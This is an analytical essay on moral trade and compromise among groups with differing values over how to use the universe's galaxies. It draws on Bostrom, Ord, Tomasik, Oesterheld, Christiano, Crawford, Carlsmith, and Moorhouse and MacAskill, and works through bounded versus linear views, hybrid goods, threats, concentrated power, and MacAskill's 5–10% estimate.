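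In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom supposes that a superintelligent AI is trying to do what is morally right, and that hedonistic utilitarianism is the correct morality. The AI would then turn the accessible universe into hedonium, and everyone now alive would probably die, because simulating human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom suggests setting aside a small preserve, "say, the Milky Way", for humans and other animals, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. He says he would be inclined to prefer this, and that the preference is consistent with giving morality great weight.

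Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes the passage and disagrees. He argues that choosing the preserve affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to whether the choice is right. If 10²⁴ beings thrive in the preserve where 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived, then by the hedonist's standards the choice is far worse than every other immoral act in history. He compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve anyway.

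Haggstrom's argument seems right for a hedonist who already controls everything. If she gives up one galaxy, she loses a galaxy of bliss, however many others she has. But if someone might stop her, it matters how small a fraction of the galaxies she gives up. If the people who want the Milky Way have a 1% chance of preventing the whole conversion, removing that risk is worth 200 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies to her, and they are asking for one. She should give them the Milky Way in exchange for not resisting whenever their chance of stopping her is above 1 in 20 billion.

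Ord (2015), in *Moral trade*, named and developed the general idea. In a moral trade, each party thinks the exchange makes the world better or helps them meet their moral obligations, whereas an ordinary trade leaves each party better off. One of Ord's examples involves Victoria, who cares mainly about animals, and Paul, who thinks animals don't matter morally but poverty does. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would do this without the other's promise. Paul is glad that his small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering.

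Tomasik also quotes a 2008 proposal by Ord. Charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate could each divert the same amount of money from their campaigns to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. If their campaigns cancel out, this leaves neither side worse off on gun control. The donor in the previous section made the same trade between her own conflicting aims when she bought bed nets instead of paying both for births and for preventing them.

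### Dividing the galaxies

A division works best when one group needs very little. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy. In his summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill gives a similar example in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread joy elsewhere.

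The table applies the earlier bounded formula to a group that shares the 20 billion galaxies with a linear group. Each score is a fraction of what the group would get if it controlled everything, and neither group values what the other makes.

| Where the bounded group gets halfway to its ceiling | Galaxies it keeps | Its score | Linear group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 1 | over 99.999999% | 99.999999995% |
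| One galaxy | 1 | 50% | 99.999999995% |
| One galaxy | 99 | 99% | 99.9999995% |
| One billion galaxies | 5 billion | 87.5% | 75% |

Even in the last row, where the bounded group is hard to satisfy, the two scores add up to far more than 100%. A linear group can also share the total with a great many partners with modest needs, because a million groups with 99 galaxies each would take only about 0.5% of it.

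Tomasik thinks it would be easiest to agree on a division before anyone sends out the first probes to settle space. The groups could assign each other different regions, or agree on one mixed plan and have every probe carry it. A mixed plan makes it harder for a group to cheat by settling more than its share.

Some groups would refuse any division. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value for certain, but a coin toss for all of it would give half the maximum on average, so the agent prefers to gamble. He suspects such agents are rare.

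### What groups can trade

Two groups that each want a large share of the universe can still gain if they want different parts of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill list four differences that would remain in a technologically mature society: groups may value different natural resources, locations, or times, and they may have different attitudes to risk.

Tomasik illustrates the first with a group that maximises paperclips and needs planets for their iron and carbon, and a group that simulates flourishing lives and needs stars for their energy. Suppose each group starts with half of the stars and half of the planets, and gets 90% of its maximum value from the kind it needs more. If the first group trades its stars for the second group's planets, both rise from 50% of their maximum to 90%. This works even if each group's value is linear in resources. But the gain shrinks if technology makes the resources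 more interchangeable. If each group got only 55% of its value from the kind it prefers, the trade would raise both from 50% to only 55%.

When parties differ in how much they care about location, one can satisfy the other while giving up very little. People who value the Solar System for its own sake want one star system out of about 10²², and a utilitarian who is indifferent between stars could let them have it in return for almost any concession, however small.

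Timing matters because other galaxies are so far away that light takes about 2.5 million years to reach even the nearest large one. Someone who values benefits 0.01% less for each year of delay gives that galaxy practically no weight. They would sell a claim to it for a small amount of something available now, and a patient group would be happy to buy it.

Attitudes to risk can differ too, and even a very advanced civilisation may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant region. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one alien civilisation occupies the whole region. A bounded group that gets halfway to its ceiling with one galaxy would prefer one safe galaxy to any number of galaxies there, because the region can't give it more than half its ceiling on average. A linear group would trade a safe galaxy for any number of the risky ones above two.

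Groups can also trade resources to get others to make the same goods differently. In one of Tomasik's scenarios, several groups want to run computations that would cause suffering as a by-product. Negative utilitarians could give them some stars in exchange for using a method that takes slightly more resources but causes no suffering.

### The 1/*n* test

Two groups that want the same resources for different purposes may be able to share them if some use of them scores well on both value systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. For example, hedonists may care only about bliss, and some objective-list theorists mainly about wisdom. They could agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

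Whether they should depends on what they would get by dividing. Let there be *n* equally powerful groups, all with linear views, each of which sees no value in what the others would make on their own. If they divide the universe evenly, each gets 1/*n* of its maximum. If they fill it with a hybrid good instead, each gets whatever the hybrid scores on its own view. So the hybrid is better for everyone only if it scores above 1/*n* on every view. (With unequal power, it has to beat each group's own share.)

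For two groups, the threshold is 0.5, which is what each gets from an even division. If a hybrid, beings that are both blissful and wise, scores 0.9 on both views, both groups should want it. If the hybrid scores 0.01 on both views, each group would lose 98% of what an even division gives it, so the groups should divide the resources.

Which score is more realistic depends on how much the two goods have in common. Let the best blissful mind and the best wise mind each take one unit of resources, and let *c* be the part that a single mind could use for both purposes, such as memory. A mind that is fully blissful and fully wise then takes 2 − *c* units, so on each view it scores

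1 / (2 − *c*)

If the two minds have nothing in common, the score is 0.5, which is no better than making them separately. A score of 0.9 requires an overlap of about 89%. The score can fall below 0.5 if the goods interfere with each other, for example if the most intense bliss leaves no room for thought.

Hedonists have a particular reason to expect a low score. In the earlier illustration, pleasure took only 1% of a mind's computation, and engineers produced hedonium by removing the other 99%. A wise mind needs much of that 99%, so it might score close to 1 for people who value wisdom but only about 0.01 for a hedonist. The hedonist would do far better with half the universe.

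One good can also contain another, but not the reverse. Tomasik imagines a staple maximiser with half as much power as a paperclip maximiser, so a straightforward division would give it a third of the resources. If somebody then finds a design for staples that can hold paperclips, the staple maximiser can offer to include the paperclips in return for more than a third. Both can gain from this trade, but the paperclip maximiser has no similar offer to make.

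The threshold falls as the number of groups rises, so goods that score badly on every view can still win. The table compares two hybrids against an even division.

| Number of equal groups | Each group's score from dividing | Hybrid scoring 0.9, compared with dividing | Hybrid scoring 0.01, compared with dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 times as good | one fiftieth as good |
| 100 | 0.01 | 90 times as good | exactly as good |
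| 1 million | 0.000001 | 900,000 times as good | 10,000 times as good |

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes a closely related argument about people who care somewhat about shared moral goods but more about selfish goods that benefit nobody else. Each person does best by spending on herself, whatever the others do. But everyone may be better off if they all agree to fund the shared goods, because each person then benefits from what the others spend. So in a society with a million different ideals, something that scores only 0.01 on each ideal could be far better for everyone than if each person built a private paradise.

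However, a hybrid that suits everyone gets harder to find as more groups join. If each additional group's requirements reduce the hybrid's score by 10% on every view, a hybrid for *n* groups scores 0.9 to the power *n* − 1. This beats an even division for up to 34 groups but not for 35 or more. Forty groups would do better to form four coalitions of ten, each with its own hybrid. Every group would then get about 9.7% of its maximum, compared with 2.5% from an even division. If each additional group halves the score instead, no hybrid ever beats dividing.

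### Why two linear views may gain little

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that good hybrids, meaning uses of resources that suit two views at once, will be common among linear views. If the most value-efficient use of resources is very specific on each view, a hybrid is unlikely to be much better on either view than splitting the resources between them.

We can test this with Ada and Ben, who searched a million arrangements earlier. They can split the universe and each fill half with their favourite arrangement, or fill all of it with a hybrid, the arrangement that maximises the lower of their two scores. The table shows the typical share of their own maximum that each person gets from dividing and from the hybrid. The figures for dividing include any value each finds in the other's half.

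| Correlation between their scores | Normal | Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | Lognormal, log standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98% or 98% | 81% or 77% | 62% or 46% |
| 0.5 | 90% or 92% | 55% or 42% | 50% or 7% |
| 0 | 79% or 85% | 50% or 19% | 50% or 0.7% |

The hybrid is slightly better when value is normally distributed, but not otherwise. With a fat tail, each person's favourite is so much better than anything that suits them both that they should usually divide the resources and pursue their favourites separately. So premise 1, which makes partial goods look worthless, also makes hybrids less useful. But the model treats each arrangement as a random draw, and engineers who deliberately combine bliss with wisdom might find much better hybrids than random draws would.

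Similar values don't guarantee a good hybrid. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods. No act of worship can serve both, so neither can offer the other much more than a share of the temples. Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, has less in common with either of them but is a better trading partner. She could leave the temples to Annie in exchange for some wilderness. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow Freud's phrase "narcissism of small differences" for disagreements like Annie and Bob's, between people who care about the same part of life but want different things from it.

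If linear groups can't gain much from each other, how well things go on any one linear view depends mainly on how many resources its supporters control before they trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences. With one altruist in a thousand people, altruists would be about 1% of those with linear preferences, and they would still have to agree among themselves.

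More people may also develop linear preferences as they get richer. Someone whose ordinary wants are easy to satisfy will spend further wealth on whatever she never gets enough of, such as a longer life or a collection of galaxies. MacAskill considers this one of the main challenges for trade, but he still thinks compromise and partial moral agreement are good reasons for optimism. In *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. His more recent estimate is 5–10%.

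### Partners nobody will ever meet

All these bargains involve people who can make offers to each other. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that people can also cooperate with agents too far away to ever exchange signals with them.

He starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, either to cooperate, which gives each of the others $2, or to defect, which gives themselves $5. Whatever the others do, each person makes $5 more by defecting. But each gets only $5 if everyone defects, compared with $38 if everyone cooperates. Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason in much the same way should each cooperate, since the others will probably reach the same decision. He called this "superrationality". When he tried a similar game on friends and colleagues,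 14 defected and six cooperated.

The universe may be large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do but have other values. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy society with art, science and trade, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may face the opposite choice, in an interesting world full of misery. If each helps the other, both do much better. The first agent should help if doing so raises her chance of getting 100 in return by more than one percentage point.

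The requirements for this kind of cooperation resemble those for ordinary trade. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, in separate universes with a hundred tons of steel each. Every ton that one of them uses for the other's goal is lost to their own, so neither gains from cooperating. He expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible, as when a society's citizens are both happy and virtuous. Cooperation also requires that the distant agents care about what happens here and that we have some idea of what they value.

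Many decision theorists would reject the argument because our choices don't cause anything to happen in those distant places. Oesterheld concedes that no experiment could settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists further work on the idea, now called "evidential cooperation in large worlds", up to 2025, but the organisation doesn't currently treat it as a research priority.

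Another proposal combines distant possibilities with the bargaining inside one person's mind. Before a person knows how much influence she will have, the moral theories she finds credible could agree on when each of them gets to guide her. Let her be torn equally between a theory that asks only whether each individual follows moral rules and a utilitarian theory that asks how much good people do. If people's impact has a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, the least influential 75% account for only 37% of the total. The rule-based theory could guide her if she turns out to be among them, and the utilitarian theory if she is in the top quarter. The rule-based theory then gets 75% of what it wants and the utilitarian theory 63%, instead of 50% each. (Many people would object to a deal that frees the most powerful from moral rules.)

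The same bargain could apply to uncertainty about the size of the universe. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and one is a billion times larger than the other. Under a linear theory, an extra two-billionth of the influence in the large universe is worth as much as the theory's half of the influence in the small one. A theory that values both universes equally would gain a lot from that trade. Bounded views would then decide what to do in a small universe, as in the previous section, where every theory got the same total influence. But no such deal ever took place, and it isn't clear why a person who already knows her situation should act as if it had.

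### What gets made and what has value

Compromise can ensure that partial goods exist on a very large scale. A galaxy has room for about 500 billion common-sense utopias, at one per star system. Dividing resources can also give nearly everyone most of what they want when some groups are easily satisfied. The next table shows this for a linear hedonist, who thinks a galaxy of friends is worth a thousandth of a galaxy of hedonium, and a bounded friendship view, which reaches half of its maximum value with one star system.

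| Future | Hedonist's score | Friendship view's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonium everywhere | 1 | 0 |
| Communities of friends everywhere | 0.001 | 1 |
| One galaxy of friends, hedonium elsewhere | 0.99999999995 | over 0.99999999 |

The divided future also helps someone who is unsure which view is right. It gets nearly the maximum score on both views, so its average is close to the best possible average on any common scale. Common-sense utopia's average, in the previous section, depended heavily on the choice of scale. If both views are linear and have different ideals, no future scores nearly the maximum on both unless there is a good hybrid.

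But the deal doesn't change what the hedonist thinks friendship is worth. On her view, the galaxy of friends contributes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the maximum, with or without the deal. Its other value to her is instrumental. If giving up the galaxy removes a 1% risk of losing everything, it secures about 0.01 of the maximum, which is 200 billion times the terminal value she sees in the galaxy of friends. She would let the other side fill the galaxy with paperclips on the same terms if that was what it wanted.

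Tomasik says that people can compromise without giving any moral weight to what others want, and that compromise is worthwhile even with people whose goals they dislike. Oesterheld likewise describes helping distant agents as an instrumental goal. In Ord's example, Paul still thinks that animals don't matter. If Victoria stopped donating, he would have no reason of his own to keep avoiding meat, except perhaps his promise.

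The lives of the friends in the preserved galaxy can go well without the hedonist's approval, and by the friends' own standards almost nothing is missing. She and they disagree about whether those lives would be worth creating if nobody had bargained for them. She still thinks hedonium would be a thousand times better.

Tomasik notes that some people who compromise come to see the compromise position as right in itself, while others still see it as a concession. If the hedonist's descendants grew up beside the galaxy of friends and learned to love it for its own sake, it would score higher by their standards. But they would no longer be hedonists, and its score on hedonism would not change.

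## What can make a compromise fail

The hedonist who gave up one galaxy to protect the rest controlled nearly everything before she bargained. Most groups will start with much less. If supporters of a linear view find no good hybrids to share with others, the future's value to them is roughly the fraction of resources they end up with. Supporters of a bounded view may need only a galaxy or two, but someone must be willing to give those up.

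### Who will hold the resources

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compares two reasons for hope. People who want good lives for themselves may bargain their way to a pleasant world, or altruists may use their influence to make the world good. He thinks the altruists matter much more, because self-interest gives people little reason to create large, happy populations or to make sure that the minds filling the future can feel joy. He suspects that, by his roughly utilitarian standards, altruists would account for most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

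Altruists with 1% of resources produce most of the future's value only if they get more than 99 times as much value from each unit of resources as everyone else. Even then, the future could still be poor. If the ratio is exactly 99, the altruists' 1% and the others' 99% each contribute 0.01, so the whole future is worth 0.02, on a scale where 1 is the value of using all resources as the altruists do.

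But Christiano expects the altruists' share to grow. He argues that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness, because anyone with plans for the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources first. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about later generations may have more children to influence those generations. Evolution hasn't worked this way so far because animals don't plan far ahead and parents can't reliably pass on their values. Machines that planned well and copied their values exactly would remove both obstacles. Selfish short-term wants would then lose influence to people's wishes for the long term, which he thinks are mostly altruistic. He guesses that a future based on a successful bargain among those wishes would be perhaps 10 times worse than one based on his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse.

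A commenter objected that people would have to build such machines before competition changed their values. Christiano replied that he put the probability of their managing it above 50% but below 90%. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that patience can serve any goal, including a selfish or misguided one. Patient people also need time to get rich, and they won't have it if others make the most important decisions soon and those decisions last.

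Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests Christiano's argument with an equation from evolutionary game theory. Let *x* be a group's share of the population, *f* the rate at which it spreads, and *F* the average rate for the whole population. The group's share then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (*f* − *F*)

In Crawford's example, altruists who care about the long term start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 per year, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. After ten years, the altruists make up 60%. Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the distant future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share now peaks at just over 20%, and under the model's equation it falls back to about 1% by year 20.

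Crawford admits that no group is likely to spread faster than the others forever. In another of his examples, altruists start at 5% and grow steadily, while ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each. The altruists overtake them because only one fanatical group spreads quickly at a time. So the outcome depends on growth rates that nobody knows how to estimate.

Crawford also thinks caution is a handicap. An altruist who knows how much is at stake, and how unsure she is about both the facts and morality, will hesitate to do anything drastic, while a fanatic or a politician who thinks only about the next few years may not. But altruists may reason better and cooperate more easily. Crawford concludes that there is no principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good. This is a reasonable objection to Christiano's confidence, but it supports a pessimistic forecast no more than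 an optimistic one.

### Racing against Locusts

Altruists might also lose a race for the galaxies to rivals who care only about winning it. In a thought experiment from 2012, two neighbouring civilisations start settling space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

The Eudaimonians can act almost exactly as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating good lives. Their probes need extra instructions for that last step, but these might take up a billionth of the probes' data storage and slow them by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind once the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. In a universe with endless room, they would eventually lose nearly everything because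 of even this small lag. But because space is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race ends before the lag matters. If the two civilisations divide the galaxies evenly and the Locusts' half is worthless, the result is half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly on a linear view.

Carlsmith is less sure that good values carry such a small penalty. In *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* (2025), he discusses the assumption that people with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. He worries that a Locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would refuse to do. Two groups that both want to use galaxies can agree not to burn them, but nobody can make that deal with Locusts, because they want to burn resources.

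Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps. People with good values may refuse to lie, steal, or use an effective strategy that involves suffering, and they may have fragile humans to protect. Those who want to prevent suffering may settle space more cautiously than those who care only about creating pleasure.

If attackers have the advantage over defenders, a division of the galaxies may not last, even between groups that want it to. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that a civilisation can defend a galaxy once it has settled there. One reader who replied to him thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage, and so expected unrestrained Locusts to reduce the future's value by about 20%.

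### Will the rich be generous?

Another reason to expect altruists to control a lot is that as people get richer, each extra dollar they spend on ordinary wants satisfies them less, so people with even a weak wish to help others might eventually give away most of their money. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is √*x* + 0.025*y*, where *x* is the number of dollars she spends on her ordinary wants and *y* the number she gives away. Spending her first few dollars on herself satisfies her far more than giving them away would. But once she has spent $400 on herself, each further dollar satisfies her more if she gives it away, so a billionaire with these preferences would donate all but $400.

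Real billionaires don't behave this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. They assume a real return of 5%, which gives $800 billion a year in income, and estimate that billionaires donate about $50 billion of it, or 6%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain in a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* that the $50 billion is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. They also note that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so donations may be 20–50% of what they spend. This weakens the evidence considerably, because someone who reinvests a fortune hasn't yet decided what it is for and may still give it away.

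However, the wants that remain once ordinary ones are satisfied needn't be altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone might want ever more copies of himself, ever more shrines to his own image, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Ideological projects can also absorb any amount of resources.

This affects their ten-in-*N* guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. They don't derive the number ten, but it would follow if every altruist and one in ten people overall had linear preferences. People with bounded preferences have little use for distant galaxies and will sell them cheaply, so the tenth with linear preferences could end up with nearly all of them. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would then get about 10% of the galaxies. If getting richer gave everyone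 linear preferences, altruists would get only 1%.

Under the ten-in-*N* guess, altruists would have to make up one in 20 people to get half of the galaxies. Even then, the future would be half as good as possible on a linear view only if they all agreed on what was best.

### Threats

In an ordinary moral trade, each side gets something it wants, and nobody has to make the world worse to reach the deal. But if Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten him by committing to mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, animals suffer. If he gives in, Alice uses the resources for something he sees no value in. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

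The technology that makes trade easier could also make threats more dangerous. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts, so that strangers could trade without trusting each other. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill warns that groups might also bind themselves, or even alter their own minds, so that they would produce what others hate unless their demands were met. Alice might prefer not to carry out her threat, but Bob will believe it only if she has given up the choice. If she was wrong to expect him to give in, the animals suffer even though neither of them wanted that.

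Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold a good she could provide with few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats because threatening a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources.

How much damage executed threats do depends on how heavily a view weighs bad things. Let *s* be the share of all resources that goes to what a linear view considers best, and *t* the share that goes to executed threats against it. Let *w* be how bad a unit of resources is when used for such a threat, compared with how good it is in its best use. The value of the future is then

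*s* − *wt*

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, 1% of resources go to executed threats, and they implicitly assume that the rest are used perfectly. The table compares this with a more modest outcome, in which the view's supporters control a tenth of the resources and everything else is neutral.

| How heavily bads weigh (*w*) | Value if *s* is 0.99 and *t* is 0.01 | Value if *s* is 0.1 and *t* is 0.01 | Share of resources that cancels the value of a tenth |
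|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.9 | 0.1% |

If a view's supporters get only a small part of the universe from bargaining, threats can much more easily make the outcome's total value negative on that view. For example, if bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, threats that use a thousandth of all resources cancel everything the supporters gain from a tenth of them.

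Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion and have no way to win them back. Bob could try to commit first to never giving in, so that Alice would gain nothing by threatening him. But this protects him only if she believes him before she makes her own commitment.

Laws against threats might help. Most legal systems already ban blackmail and threats of violence, but in *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that none bans every threat that destroys value. They aren't sure that groups with very different values would agree on such a law and keep to it, and they say they haven't looked into the subject deeply. Little has been published about it, partly because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely.

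### Which views do well

The next table shows whether Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would lead to a mostly-great future. A bounded view is joint if it subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling, and separate if it limits each on its own.

| View | If some groups carry out threats on a small scale | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint, bads don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
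| Bounded, joint, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, separate | Unlikely, and the future may be worth zero or less | Likely |
| Linear, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
| Linear, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

They conclude that preventing threats is worth giving up a lot, since most views are vulnerable to them. They also conclude that, because some views need so few resources, giving their supporters a small fraction of all resources would secure a near-best future by the standards of many views at once.

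The verdict on joint views with heavy bads needs a qualification, because on these views a small difference in the resources used by threats can decide whether the future is nearly perfect or worse than extinction. Suppose that bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods and the ceiling is low. If threats use 0.5% of resources and good things use the rest, the surplus of good is 49.5% of the value of the whole universe at its best. That is far above the ceiling, so the future is nearly perfect. If threats use 1%, the bads outweigh the goods and the future is worse than extinction.

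The table also overstates the prospects for separate aggregation. As described earlier, if the limits are low enough, one terrible star system out of 10²² keeps the future from being mostly great, whatever caused the harm. Supporters of this view would therefore have to prevent threats and also pay everyone who was cruel or careless to stop.

### Concentrated power

A view can't gain from trade if none of its supporters has anything to trade. Suppose one person in a thousand holds a certain view and a ruling group is a random sample of humanity. A group of ten has a 1% chance of including at least one supporter, a group of a hundred has a 9.5% chance, and a group of ten thousand has a chance of over 99.99%.

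This matters most to bounded views. The supporter's expected share of power is one thousandth in each case, so someone with a linear view and no chance of profitable trades can expect the same value on average however many rulers there are. Someone who needs only one galaxy would almost certainly get it from a group of ten thousand and would probably get nothing from a group of ten. (Real rulers aren't a random sample, of course. Crawford thinks fanatics are more willing to seize power ruthlessly, which would make small groups worse for most other views.)

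Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (February 2026) gives people with linear views a reason to want many owners too. Suppose people have $100 trillion in total and can spend it on ordinary wants, private projects such as simulated copies of themselves, or something that everybody values slightly. Each person values a dollar spent on private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

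| Who controls the money | Ordinary wants | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost everything | Nothing |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

When ten billion people agree to contribute together, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars to the shared good. That is enough to outweigh their strong preference for private projects, but a single ruler has nobody to make this agreement with.

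An agreement to pay for shared goods would be difficult to reach, because everyone does best if the others pay. If a contract requires every signature, one person can block it by refusing, and if it requires only 90%, people are tempted to let others sign. With good enough technology, people might alter their own minds to stop caring about a shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought's researchers therefore favour a government that can tax people to pay for shared goods.

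Forethought is unsure how general the result is. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their money on shared goods, as many seem to today, neither coordination nor the number of owners makes any difference. If each person wants a fixed amount for herself before giving anything, having more owners can leave less for shared goods, since more people have to be satisfied first. The good that people agree on may also be worthless by the standards of a particular view. One of Forethought's examples is leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves.

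Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against the conclusion that someone who expects few others to share her values should gather as much power as she can. Suppose that values never converge, and that a person with a billionth of all power can expect a future worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if she had complete control. Becoming a hundred times as powerful would raise that to a millionth. Now suppose that values converge widely, and that the future will be worth 10% of its potential if humanity survives. She could then add as much value by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000. MacAskill thinks one person's career can achieve more than that. This seems a bold assumption, since 100,000 such careers would be enough to raise the chance of survival from zero to one.

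### Bans and late bargains

Spreading power widely doesn't protect a minority if the majority can forbid what it values. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example is that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly and most people don't care much about. In his summary, MacAskill suggests that a hedonist could see this as a ban on the best goods money can buy. A hedonist would lose far more from a similar ban on hedonium. If she owned a tenth of the galaxies but could use them only for things she considers a thousandth as good, her share would be worth 0.0001 of the maximum to her instead of 0.1.

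Bans and protection from threats are hard to separate. A government strong enough to stop Alice from mistreating animals is also strong enough to outlaw hedonium, and a majority that finds such blissful, solitary minds repugnant might see little difference between the two uses of power.

How a society votes can also matter. People may vote to show loyalty to their group, without considering what is best. Even a well-designed procedure for giving people what they want can produce a different result from one that combines their best guesses about what is right.

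The terms a group can get depend on when it bargains. Suppose an altruist with a linear view bargains with a woman who wants a comfortable life and also wants to own galaxies. A comfortable life is worth as much to her as all 20 billion galaxies, and without a deal neither of them gets anything. If they have equal bargaining power, the Nash formula gives her a comfortable life and the altruist every galaxy. If she is already rich when they bargain, she keeps her comfortable life even without a deal, so only the galaxies are left to bargain over, and the same formula gives her 10 billion.

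People may also agree more easily now because they don't know what they would want after long reflection. Someone who doesn't know which side she will end up on has a reason to accept a fair procedure, and she may lose that reason once she finds out. But an early agreement could permanently bind people to values they would later reject.

### The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent

MacAskill earlier estimated that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is under 1% of its potential. Some of the arguments about partial agreement and trade persuaded him to move closer to 10%. After analysing them in more depth, he lowered the figure slightly, to 5–10%.

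This is his own best guess, and *Convergence and Compromise* contains no model that produces it. Under the ten-in-*N* guess, a linear view could expect 5–10% if one person in 100 or 200 were an altruist and all the altruists agreed, but nobody knows how many altruists there will be or how much they will agree. Very different prospects could also have the same expected value, such as a 7% chance of a best feasible future with almost no value otherwise, and a future that is certain to be worth 0.07.

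The revision still has practical consequences. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, as in the earlier example, and surviving futures have an expected value of 10%, perfecting those futures is 36 times as valuable as making survival certain. The ratio is 76 if the expected value is 5%, and almost 400 if it is 1%. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, quotes MacAskill's observation that raising the expected value from 10% to 12.5% would be as valuable as making survival certain.

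Readers have not agreed on a better number. In the April 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant said they were similarly pessimistic but was reluctant to give a figure because they were so unsure how to quantify their view.

MacAskill's estimate also leaves out the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which he calls "a big caveat". In the same thread, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely. A 5% to 10% chance that the future turns out as bad as the best feasible future is good would be enough to cancel the estimate. On a view that values the worst feasible future at −10,000, a chance of 1 in 100,000 would be enough.
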